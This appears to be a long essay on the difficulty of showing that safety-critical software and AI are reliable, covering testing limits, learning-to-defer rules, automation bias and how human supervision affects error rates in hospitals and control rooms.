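A machine that only just meets the target would probably fail the test, since its chance of running that long without a failure is 5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of passing, it would need a true failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the target. If it fails once, its makers can continue the test, but they need about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours in total.

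Ten thousand identical machines could complete the 3 × 10⁸ hours in under three and a half years. But their hours can be combined only if the machines stay the same and work in the conditions they will meet in use. Sifakis points out that regulators certify an aircraft as a product that nobody may modify, so its makers store enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production, whereas Tesla may update the software in its cars every month. In one month, 10,000 cars running day and night would accumulate 7.3 million hours, which gives a bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 40 times the target. Tesla would need a separate argument for counting those hours after the next update.

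According to Douglas, Sifakis objected in Heidelberg to car makers who treat a hundred million miles without an accident as proof of safety. Such a record would be impressive, since human drivers have many minor collisions over that distance. But it would only put an upper bound of three per hundred million miles on the rate of fatal accidents, which is higher than the American rate of a little over one death per hundred million miles.

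Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a single failure. With ten copies, usually the most that testers can afford, the average wait would still be about 114,000 years.

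Fixing faults as they are found doesn't shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Early repairs help most because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

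Systems that rarely receive an input are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system gets one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They warn that these systems usually need more computing for each input, and that someone has to determine whether each answer is right. Checking the answers would be a serious problem for a program that reads scans. It might process a million scans in a few days, but establishing which patients had a tumour could take years.

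Faster computers have since made very large simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but point out that the main doubt is then about the test itself. A billion simulated demands prove little if the simulator omits the conditions that cause failures, or if the program that checks the results makes mistakes.

Learned components are also hard to test. Engineers often test a system in the hardest conditions and infer that it can handle easier ones, but Sifakis cites simulation experiments in which this inference failed for AI driving systems. A car that gets through a complicated junction may still fail at a simpler one with fewer vehicles. Testers also have no accepted way to measure how much of the range of possible situations their tests cover.

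### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini examined whether engineers could combine testing with what they already know. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for *t*₀ hours without failure, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and the observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before the system had an even chance of surviving a billion more.

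Someone who already has strong grounds for confidence can claim higher reliability. But Littlewood and Strigini found that to claim an even chance of a million failure-free hours after only 1,000 hours of testing, an observer essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins. That belief then needs a justification other than the test.

A developer's past record is one possible basis for trust. If a method has produced *n* sufficiently reliable systems in *n* attempts, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the probability that the next system will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the next system falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

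Redundancy looks more promising if the redundant programs fail independently. Suppose three teams each write a program for the same job, and the system follows the majority. If each program fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together in about three runs in a trillion (3 × 10⁻¹²). At one run a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, which is Sifakis's target. Butler and Finelli show that without independence the rate could be as high as one failure in a hundred hours. They also describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

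Some inputs are difficult for both programs and people. If program A fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so program B is more likely to fail on it too. Neural networks trained on the same scans may well share errors in this way, and so may a network and a radiologist when a tumour is faint. A human check therefore reduces a machine's error rate by less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest.

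Mathematical proof can support much stronger claims because it covers every case. Johnson and Butler, also at NASA, argue in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system to allow it. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, so it can't reveal that the description is wrong.

In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini treat proof as evidence that a program has no faults at all, rather than as evidence of a particular failure rate. Suppose engineers are 99 per cent sure that a small shutdown program is perfect, and know that even a faulty version would fail on at most one demand in 10,000. The probability of failure is then at most 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or one in a million per demand. Testing alone would need three million failure-free demands to support that claim. The 99 per cent figure is the weak point, because hardly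 anyone records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The argument doesn't help with a neural network that recognises tumours, since engineers can't prove it correct and don't expect it to be perfect.

Combining a good record, long testing and redundancy justifies more confidence than any of them alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to be modest. They suggested designing the rest of the system so that no single program needs to be extremely reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry took this approach and did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail in fewer than one demand in 10,000. Testers can support that figure by running 30,000 realistic demands without a failure. Separate safety mechanisms provide the rest of the protection.

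Some requirements have exceeded such limits. In 2011, the two authors noted that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, which was 100 times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B plant 20 years earlier. But they denied that any one numerical limit applies to all software, because a protection program of a few lines allows much better evidence than an air traffic control network.

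### Does a trusted machine have to be accountable?

Sifakis argued in September 2026 that good behaviour in tests would not be enough even if the tests were better. He thinks an AI system could pass medical finals as well as a student, but that this should not qualify it to practise medicine, just as passing a human driving test should not qualify it to drive. An examiner assumes that a human learner understands the traffic rules, is aware of what other drivers intend, and can make ethical judgements in unforeseen circumstances. The test samples a small part of driving. These assumptions justify trusting the learner with the rest, but nobody can make them about a machine that produces the same answers.

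He calls such qualities cognitive properties, because they depend on how an agent reaches its decisions. If a car runs a red light, for example, observers can't tell from its movements whether it lacked the rule or ranked another goal above it. They would have to inspect its knowledge and reasoning, which current AI systems don't allow.

Sifakis also argues that people trust a doctor partly because the doctor knows the rules and may suffer punishment for breaking them, whereas "it does not make sense to put a machine in jail". A developer can attach a huge penalty to killing someone, but for a machine the penalty is only a negative score. He concludes that nobody should deploy a system where trust is essential if nobody can verify the cognitive properties that trust requires.

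The point about exams is sound, because it concerns how far testers can generalise from a small sample of behaviour. The point about punishment is weaker, because Sifakis counts anti-lock braking and aircraft landing among the tasks that machines already do, and those machines cannot be punished either. People accept them because engineers have strong evidence about how they behave and independent institutions check that evidence. Accountability seems to matter most when the evidence is incomplete, as it is for learned systems.

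Punishment can also work by giving the people who control a machine a reason to make it safer, even if it doesn't hurt the machine. Sifakis himself says that developers specify a machine's norms and values. The European Union's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm from a defect, even without negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A hospital could also be liable for using a surgical robot on operations it was never approved for.

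Liability has gaps, however. It compensates victims only after the harm, and a small company may go bankrupt before paying. Victims may struggle to show that a defect in an opaque network caused their injury, although the directive lets courts presume this in some complex cases. Liability covers injury and property damage but not purely financial losses, so it would not help a firm ruined by a trading program.

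The blame may also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this problem to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had been commanded to close. The operators still received much of the blame.

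Safety standards can encourage organizations to make people responsible for accidents they cannot prevent. In his Milan slides, Sifakis complained that existing standards give a system credit for having a human assistant who is ultimately responsible for safety. A hospital could earn that credit by placing a surgeon beside a robot, even if the surgeon could not see an error developing or stop the robot in time. If a patient then died, blaming the surgeon would punish someone who could not have prevented the death and give the manufacturer little reason to correct the fault.

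## How can a designer choose who does what?

A designer can assign each function separately, after considering how often the machine and the available person would get it wrong, how much harm an error would do, and whether the person could act in time. Engineers have long wanted a simpler method. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what machines and people each do better. In the version that Cummings reproduces, machines are faster and more consistent, and people are better at judgement and at coping with variation.

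Critics objected that such a list encourages engineers to look for places to replace people with machines. It also becomes outdated. The 1951 list rates machines as poor at recognising patterns, which is no longer true of trained networks. And it compares people and machines in general, whereas a designer needs to know how the particular machine and operators would perform on the job.

The following procedure combines advice from several sources, none of which sets out the whole sequence:

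1. Split the task into functions and judge how hard each one is to automate.
2. Rate how severe each possible error would be, and whether anyone could undo it.
3. Compare the time available with the time a person needs.
4. Compare the evidence on machine error with the evidence on human error.
5. Choose an arrangement for each function and check what it does to the people involved.
6. State in advance what evidence would widen or narrow the machine's part.

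### Splitting the task

Suppose a hospital wants a pump that adjusts a drug to keep an intensive care patient's blood pressure from falling too low. A designer can divide the work using Sifakis's five functions. Perception means reading the pressure signal, and reflection means working out why the pressure is falling. Goal management sets the target pressure, planning computes the dose, and self-adaptation revises the estimate of how strongly this patient responds to the drug. The hospital could let the pump compute the dose and leave the target to a doctor.

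Sifakis treats the choice of autonomy level as a balance of risk and benefit that depends on four factors, including the required degree of trustworthiness. In 2018 he thought partial autonomy was the realistic choice for complex critical systems, and gave driver assistance as an example.

The other three factors are kinds of complexity. Autonomic complexity is the difficulty of the five functions themselves. It grows when signals are ambiguous or noisy, when the machine can't observe or control much of its surroundings, when goals conflict, when plans must do more than avoid a bad state, and when failures or attacks make events unpredictable. Playing chess involves only the difficulties of goals and planning, since the program has access to the whole board, while driving a car involves all of them. The pump is in between, because it can measure pressure precisely but can't observe a bleeding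 vessel.

Design complexity is how hard it is to build the system from its parts. It depends on how closely each part interacts with its surroundings and on how much the coordination between parts changes over time. One pump with one sensor is a simple design. If the hospital adds a second pump for a sedative that lowers blood pressure, each pump changes the conditions in which the other works, and somebody has to coordinate them.

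Implementation complexity concerns where computing is done and where information is kept. Parts that share one central memory can act coherently, although they may compete for access to it. Parts that only exchange messages can be far apart, but they may act on different information. For example, two pumps with separate computers might both respond to the same fall in pressure.

These factors have no common unit, so they can't be added up into a score. They are more useful for finding the function that makes a system hard to automate. For the pump, this is probably reflection, because the same fall in pressure might come from bleeding, an infection or a blocked sensor line.

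### Severity, reversibility and time

An error in the dose would do a different amount of harm from an error about the cause of low blood pressure. The pump can correct a slight overdose of a short-acting drug at its next reading. But if it treats internal bleeding as ordinary low pressure, the number on the screen may look normal while the patient continues to bleed. The designer should therefore rate each function's errors separately, and count an error as less severe only if someone would notice it in time to reverse it.

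A designer may be able to assign a task on response time alone, without comparing error rates. Cummings puts the delay between nerve and muscle at about half a second in every person, and noticing a problem and working out what to do take longer. Suppose the patient's pressure can fall to a dangerous level in two minutes. A nurse usually reaches the bed in one minute but takes four minutes on one occasion in twenty, so one emergency in twenty would get help too late. This is a strong reason to let the pump control the dose. The target pressure changes slowly, so a doctor can set it.

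### Which arrangement?

For functions that a person could perform in time, Cummings offers a rough guide to where machines are likely to do better. She starts from Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into skills, which are trained and almost automatic; rules, which involve following a procedure; and knowledge, which involves using a mental model to form a plan. Holding a pressure steady, for example, is mostly a skill, while explaining an unexpected drop takes knowledge. Cummings adds expertise, the judgement people gain by handling many different conditions. Machines suit skills best, and suit the other kinds of behaviour less as uncertainty grows. Even a skill is a good candidate for automation only if the sensors are reliable.

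Designers who use the guide still need evidence about their particular machine and staff, including error rates for both on the same kinds of case, with the same definition of an error. They also need to know how the machine affects the people around it. Cummings mentions self-driving mining trucks that follow their routes so exactly that they wear ruts in the road, which makes driving harder for people in other vehicles. Programmers have to add some variation to the trucks' paths.

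The pump could act alone within limits, act but call a doctor in some cases, propose a dose for approval, or only sound an alarm. The arrangement can also change during the task. Inga and colleagues favour flexible switching of roles, as long as people can always turn the machine off. The designer would need to define "off" carefully for the pump, since stopping the drug suddenly could kill the patient.

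*Designing automation for human use* (Parasuraman, 2000) lists the criteria for judging how tasks are divided between people and machines under the model that Parasuraman developed with Sheridan and Wickens. The four criteria about human performance come first.

| Criterion | A question to ask about the pump |
|---|---|
| Mental workload | Does it save the nurses work, or does it give them more alarms and settings to check? |
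| Situation awareness | Would a nurse arriving at the bed know that the dose had doubled in the past hour? |
| Complacency | Would anyone look for bleeding while the pressure stayed normal? |
| Skill degradation | After a year with the pump, could the nurses still adjust the drug by hand? |
| Reliability (secondary) | How often does the pump give a wrong dose? |
| Consequences of decisions and actions (secondary) | What would a wrong dose do to the patient? |
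| Ease of integration (secondary) | Does the pump work with the hospital's monitors and records? |

For critical work, designers have good reason to consider consequences first, as in the six steps, because the consequences determine how much evidence they need about everything else. The human criteria can still rule out an arrangement that looks good on reliability alone.

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, has a stricter principle in its design standard, that engineers should automate a function only if this improves the system's performance without reducing people's involvement, awareness or performance. Taken literally, this would forbid many useful machines, including automatic shutdowns that act faster than any operator could, because they reduce the operator's involvement. The principle works better as a demand that designers justify any such reduction.

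Designers can't reliably predict from theory how people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning found that models of human performance were poor predictors in twenty years of simulator studies, so the hospital would have to test the pump with its own nurses in a realistic simulation.

### When should a machine pass a case to a person?

A designer doesn't have to give a whole function to either side. The machine can keep the cases it handles well and defer the rest. For a given case *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the machine gets it wrong, *h* the probability that the person does, *C* the cost of an error and *r* the cost of the person's work. If the machine keeps the case, the expected cost is *p*(*x*)*C*. If it defers, the expected cost is *hC* + *r*. Deferring is therefore cheaper when

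*p*(*x*)*C* > *hC* + *r*, or *p*(*x*) > *h* + *r*/*C*

Suppose the person errs in 2 per cent of cases and each review costs 50.

| Cost of an error (*C*) | Review cost as a share of it (*r*/*C*) | Defer when the machine's error probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 2.005% |

As the stakes rise, the threshold for deferring to a person moves towards the human error rate, not towards zero, because people make mistakes too. Even when a mistake could kill, having a person take every case in which the machine has any doubt can therefore raise the expected cost. If the machine has a 1.5 per cent chance of error and an error costs 1,000,000, the expected cost is 15,000 if the machine keeps the case and 20,050 if it defers.

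Having a machine defer some cases to people can lead to fewer errors than using either alone. For example, a machine that errs on 0.5 per cent of 800 easy cases and 10 per cent of 200 hard ones would make 24 errors. People who err on 2 per cent of both kinds would make 20. If the machine handles the easy cases and defers the hard ones to people, the total falls to 8.

That gain depends on people being as good at the hard cases as at the easy ones. Suppose they err on 0.5 per cent of the easy cases and 8 per cent of the hard ones. Their average is still 2 per cent, but deferral now leads to 20 errors, as many as if people had done all the work, though it still saves 800 reviews. So *h* has to be the human error rate on the kind of case the machine would defer. It also has to come from people working as they would in practice, since someone who checks a machine's answer may make different errors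 from someone who starts afresh.

The formula also holds only if a human error and a machine error do equal harm. If they don't, each needs its own cost. A machine that errs 1 per cent of the time at 30,000 per error has an expected cost of 300 per case. A person who errs 2 per cent of the time at 10,000 per error has an expected cost of 200, plus 50 for the review, so the machine should defer to the person even though it errs half as often.

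Making errors reversible can change the threshold more than raising the stakes does. Suppose staff catch 95 per cent of errors in time, whoever makes them, and correcting a caught error costs 100 instead of 10,000. The average cost of an error falls to 595 (0.05 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 100), and the threshold rises from 2.5 to about 10.4 per cent, so the machine could keep many more cases.

### When nobody knows the machine's error rate well

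In practice *p*(*x*) is an estimate, and a cautious designer will compare its upper bound with the threshold. After *n* = 100 similar cases without an error, the 95 per cent upper bound, about 3/*n*, is still 3 per cent, so at *C* = 10,000 the machine would have to defer the next case. The bound falls below the threshold of 2.5 per cent after 119 cases without an error, and below 2.005 per cent after 148.

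Suppose the machine has made one error in 200 cases. The best estimate of its error rate is 0.5 per cent, but the upper bound is about 2.35 per cent. The machine could handle these cases if an error costs 10,000, but would have to defer them if an error costs 1,000,000.

This caution can raise the average cost. An observer who started with no opinion about the machine and saw it handle 100 cases without an error would put the chance of an error on the next case at 1/102, or just under 1 per cent. At *C* = 10,000, the machine's expected cost would be about 98, against 250 for the person. A designer who wanted only the lowest average cost would leave the case to the machine.

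Two reasons to favour caution are the risk that every copy of the machine has the same fault and the information that deferral produces. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that either answer a query or pass it to an expert. The system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If the system initially overestimates its accuracy, it accepts its own answers and doesn't collect the evidence that would correct the estimate.

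Their method therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of accuracy, which rises as reviews accumulate. This estimate is much more cautious than the 3/*n* bound because the system applies it repeatedly over a long run of queries. If experts had reviewed 100 answers at some level of confidence and found them all correct, the method would still allow for an error rate of about 12 per cent in a run of 50,000 queries. Experts would have to review 522 answers, and find them all correct, to bring this below 2.5 per cent.

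The human error rate may be just as uncertain. If a hospital has watched its doctors handle only 50 such cases and seen one error, the best estimate of their error rate is 2 per cent, but the upper bound is about 9 per cent. Comparing the machine's upper bound with the doctors' best estimate favours the doctors. A designer may want to favour people, but should state that preference openly.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

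*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces research on deferral to Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on classifiers with a "reject option". Such a classifier may decline to answer, for a smaller penalty than it would receive for a mistake (*Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, 2026).

If a person who never errs takes the rejected cases, *h* is zero and the rule becomes *p*(*x*) > *r*/*C*. The threshold then approaches zero as the stakes rise, so giving people every doubtful case in critical work would make sense if they never made mistakes. A constant cost of rejection could include an average rate of human error, but it couldn't reflect that a particular doctor is good at some cases and poor at others.

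*Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017) introduced learning to defer, which includes the expert's own decisions in the loss function. The system learns from past cases both how to answer and when the expert would do better, so it can take the expert's strengths and biases into account.

Training such a system is harder than stating the rule. Its designers want to minimise the number of cases that the machine and the expert together get wrong. But each case is either right or wrong, so a small change to the network's weights usually leaves the count unchanged and gives no guidance about which way to adjust them. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a substitute that changes smoothly with the weights. They treated "defer" as one more possible answer. On each case, training rewards the network for a higher score on the correct answer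 and, if the expert was right about that case, also for a higher score on "defer".

For example, suppose scans of a certain kind show a tumour 70 per cent of the time, and the expert reads 90 per cent of them correctly. With ideal training, the network's scores for "tumour", "no tumour" and "defer" are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9. "Defer" scores highest, so the expert gets the scan. This matches the rule for free reviews, since the machine would be wrong 30 per cent of the time and the expert 10 per cent.

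Mozannar and Sontag proved that their substitute is consistent, meaning that the network that minimises it also makes the fewest possible errors as a team with the expert. In practice, they added a weight that makes the machine focus on cases the expert gets wrong. Verma and Nalisnick point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) that the proof holds only when that weight is 1.

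Later research has dealt more with the experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on controlling how much work each expert gets and a 2026 paper on deferring to experts who are new to the system. Both matter in a hospital, where experts have limited time and staff change.

### Where the rule goes wrong

The rule depends on the machine's estimate of its own error. Suppose a program reports a 1 per cent chance of error on each of 1,000 cases, but gets 4 per cent of them wrong. At *C* = 10,000 it would keep them all and make 40 errors, at a cost of 400,000. People would have made 20 errors, at a cost of 250,000 including their time. Verma and Nalisnick tried to make these estimates more accurate by training a separate yes-or-no classifier for each answer and for deferral. Saketos and colleagues measured confidence by having the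 model answer the same question several times and counting how often the answers agreed. They caution that answers can agree and still be wrong.

Checking that the reported error rates match the real ones on average isn't enough. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 scans come from a familiar scanner, on which the program errs 0.5 per cent of the time, and 100 come from a new scanner, on which it errs 5.5 per cent of the time. The overall rate is 1 per cent, as reported, but the program will keep every scan from the new scanner when it should defer them all.

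Unfamiliar cases are the most difficult because the estimate of *p*(*x*) comes from similar past cases, and there may be none. In the method of Saketos and colleagues, a level of confidence with no reviewed answers gets an accuracy of zero, which favours deferral. But this doesn't help if the model is confidently wrong about a new kind of question, because the method groups that question with familiar ones that have the same level of confidence. A hospital could add a separate check for new equipment or unusual patients, though designers can only write checks for differences they have thought of.

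A person may be no better prepared than the automation for an unfamiliar case. Cummings gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice caused its speed sensors to give false readings. The pilots lacked the knowledge or experience to cope with the uncertainty. The designer therefore needs evidence that the people who receive unfamiliar cases can handle them, or a safe way to delay the decision.

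Experts also have limited time. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, deferring a case adds to the queue, so the cost of deferral includes the delay to other cases. Suppose an expert finishes one case every ten minutes, nine are already waiting, and each ten-minute wait costs 20 per case. Deferring a tenth case adds 200 in waiting costs, even if no more arrive. This raises the cost of the expert's work from 50 to 250, and the threshold at *C* = 10,000 from 2.5 to 4.5 per cent.

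Saketos and colleagues assume that their experts never err, so this calculation adds a 2 per cent human error rate to their model. In their tests on medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the expert could keep up, but was essential when cases built up. Once the queue is full, their system has to accept the machine's answer, however doubtful. A safety-critical system would need another option, such as stopping the work or calling in more staff.

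People's error rates can also change within a day, and a rule with a fixed *h* does not account for this. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74 per cent in the early morning and 71.70 per cent in the late morning. A program that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of healthy cases would have made more of these errors than the radiologists in the early morning and fewer in the late morning.

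Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether the expert was right on recent deferred cases and adjusts its deferrals. It outperformed standard learning to defer on everyday pictures, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were simulated, although the picture test used the changing accuracy of real annotators. In a hospital, it may take weeks to establish whether a radiologist was right, which is too late for the system to adjust to a morning's fatigue. Mou and colleagues also tested late and missing feedback, but again only with simulated experts.

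### What should widen or narrow the machine's part?

The designer should set the conditions for changing who does what before the machine enters service, when nobody yet has a stake in keeping things as they are. For example, the hospital might let the program handle a type of case on its own once the upper bound on its error rate falls below the threshold, and withdraw that permission if the bound rises above the threshold again. The hospital should also review the evidence after a software update, a new scanner or a change in the group of patients.

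These conditions require checked cases, including cases that the machine would normally keep. One source is a random sample that people review anyway, but the sample can't be too small. Suppose a program keeps 1,000 cases a week, its error rate rises from 1 to 4 per cent, and doctors check 20 of the cases. The program now makes about 40 errors a week, but the doctors have a 44 per cent chance of finding none of them.

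New evidence about people should also count, but the formula can mislead when it is applied to that evidence. If doctors lose practice because the machine handles most cases, their error rate rises, and the threshold rises with it. The machine then handles more cases, and the doctors get even less practice. Each change reduces the expected loss on the next case, but the doctors gradually become less able to take over when the machine fails.

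To prevent this, the hospital can include the value of practice in the calculation. If handling a case is worth 30 in maintained skill, the net cost of the doctor's work falls from 50 to 20, and the threshold at *C* = 10,000 falls from 2.5 to 2.2 per cent. Any estimate of that value will be rough, but leaving it out is equivalent to assuming that the value is zero.

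## Does human supervision make a critical system safer?

Human supervision makes a critical system safer only if the supervisor corrects more errors than they cause by overruling the machine when it is right. Let *p* be the probability that the machine gets a case wrong, *m* the share of its errors that the supervisor misses, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor wrongly overrides. If the supervisor puts right every error they notice, the share of cases that end up wrong is

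*pm* + (1 − *p*)*f*

| Machine's error rate (*p*) | Errors missed (*m*) | Correct outputs overridden (*f*) | Error rate with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1% | 1.09% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.60% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.11% |

In the top row, the supervisor makes the system slightly worse despite catching most of the machine's errors. Over 10,000 cases, the machine makes 100 errors and the supervisor corrects 90 of them. But the supervisor also introduces errors into 99 of the 9,900 cases the machine gets right, which raises the total from 100 errors to 109.

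Human supervision reduces the number of errors only when more than half of the overrides are right. A hospital or control room can check this from its own records if someone can tell afterwards whether the person or the machine was right.

The test gets harder to pass as the machine improves, because the supervisor has fewer errors to catch. If the supervisor catches 90 per cent of errors and the machine errs in 1 per cent of cases, supervision helps as long as *f* is below about 0.91 per cent. If the machine errs in 0.1 per cent of cases, *f* has to be below 0.09 per cent.

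This assumes that a missed error and a wrong override do equal harm. Suppose the supervisor can only stop the machine, a stop costs 1,000 and an uncaught error costs 100,000. With the figures in the top row, the supervisor makes 189 stops, which cost 189,000, and prevents errors that would have cost 9 million. Supervision is clearly worthwhile in this case, even though most of the stops are unnecessary. Supervisors need to be right much more often if they replace the machine's decision with their own, or if stopping the machine is itself dangerous, as it could be in the middle of an operation.

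### Why supervisors miss errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. A purported AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

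| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Anyone who accepted every suggestion for the last 40 mammograms would have got 30 per cent of them wrong. By the formula above, the inexperienced radiologists got about 38 per cent wrong, the moderately experienced about 36 per cent and the very experienced about 29 per cent. Only the very experienced group did better than accepting every suggestion, by about one percentage point.

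These figures probably exaggerate *m* and *f* for simpler decisions. The scale has several categories, so a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong category. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read. On the other hand, no hospital would knowingly use a program that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, and radiologists might trust a program more after it had been right for months.

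A pilot study at the University of Nottingham supports this. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, mammogram readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell by 32 percentage points when the AI failed to flag a cancer. Their eyes also fixed on the images less, which suggests the AI affected how they searched as well as how they judged what they saw.

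Supervisors also miss errors because errors are rare. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, cites studies showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. If a machine handles one case a minute and errs once in 1,000 cases, its supervisor will see an error about once every 17 hours.

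Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considered several ways to keep operators alert and found problems with most of them. Making them write down readings doesn't work well, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often would give them practice at spotting failures, but they would stop trusting it. An automatic alarm can watch for rare events far better than a person, but someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

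Bainbridge also pointed out a difficulty that better concentration wouldn't solve. Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions, which she called an impossible task. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't follow its reasoning as it works. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement the computer was meant to improve on.

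### People and AI together

Experiments on many kinds of task support Bainbridge's point. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a supervisor does.

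Hedges' *g* is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By this measure, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23. A hospital whose doctors now work without AI would care mainly about the 0.64. One deciding whether to keep a doctor checking a program's answers should compare the doctor and program together with the program alone.

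The result of that comparison depends on whether people or the AI are better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The second result is a concern for critical systems, since organisations often automate a task because the machine does it better.

Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with experiments that used the same design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time:

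| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People's changes to the AI's answers reduced the number of correct answers by four for every 100 hotel reviews, but increased it by 17 for every 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI.

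These results also cast doubt on some popular remedies for automation bias. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Thomas Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, on average, to how well people and AI performed together. A particular display might still help in a particular job, but its designers would have to show that it does.

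The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, and the participants included students and online workers as well as doctors. Most of the experiments counted every error equally or measured overall quality. But a supervisor who slightly lowered a drug pump's average accuracy could still be worth having if they stopped the one dose in 100,000 that would have killed a patient. The meta-analysis is therefore stronger evidence against using people to check routine outputs than against using them to catch gross errors.

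Dividing the work in advance, as a deferral rule does, might avoid the problem of checking. Only three of the 106 experiments divided a task between people and AI this way. Their average gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone was too uncertain to show a benefit.

### Taking over when the machine fails

In many systems, a supervisor who notices a failure also has to take control, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at this. An experienced plant operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, but without practice they start to overshoot and correct repeatedly, as an inexperienced operator does. Yet people usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so they need more skill than usual.

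Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state. An operator who responds to a sudden alarm has no such preparation. The automation may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it. For example, a controller that keeps adding coolant to an overheating vessel holds the temperature steady until the coolant runs out, and the operator then faces an advanced fault.

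The meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning re-examined also covers takeovers. Across 16 of the experiments, people and machines together tended to do better in routine work as the degree of automation rose (average rank correlation 0.51). Across the nine experiments that measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation broke down, people tended to do worse the higher the degree of automation had been (average correlation −0.34).

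The trade-off was sharpest where the more automated system chose actions and the less automated one only supplied or analysed information. In those experiments, the correlation was 0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Still, a plausible explanation for the pattern is that people who choose each action themselves have to keep track of the situation, whereas people who watch a machine choose can lose track without any immediate consequence.

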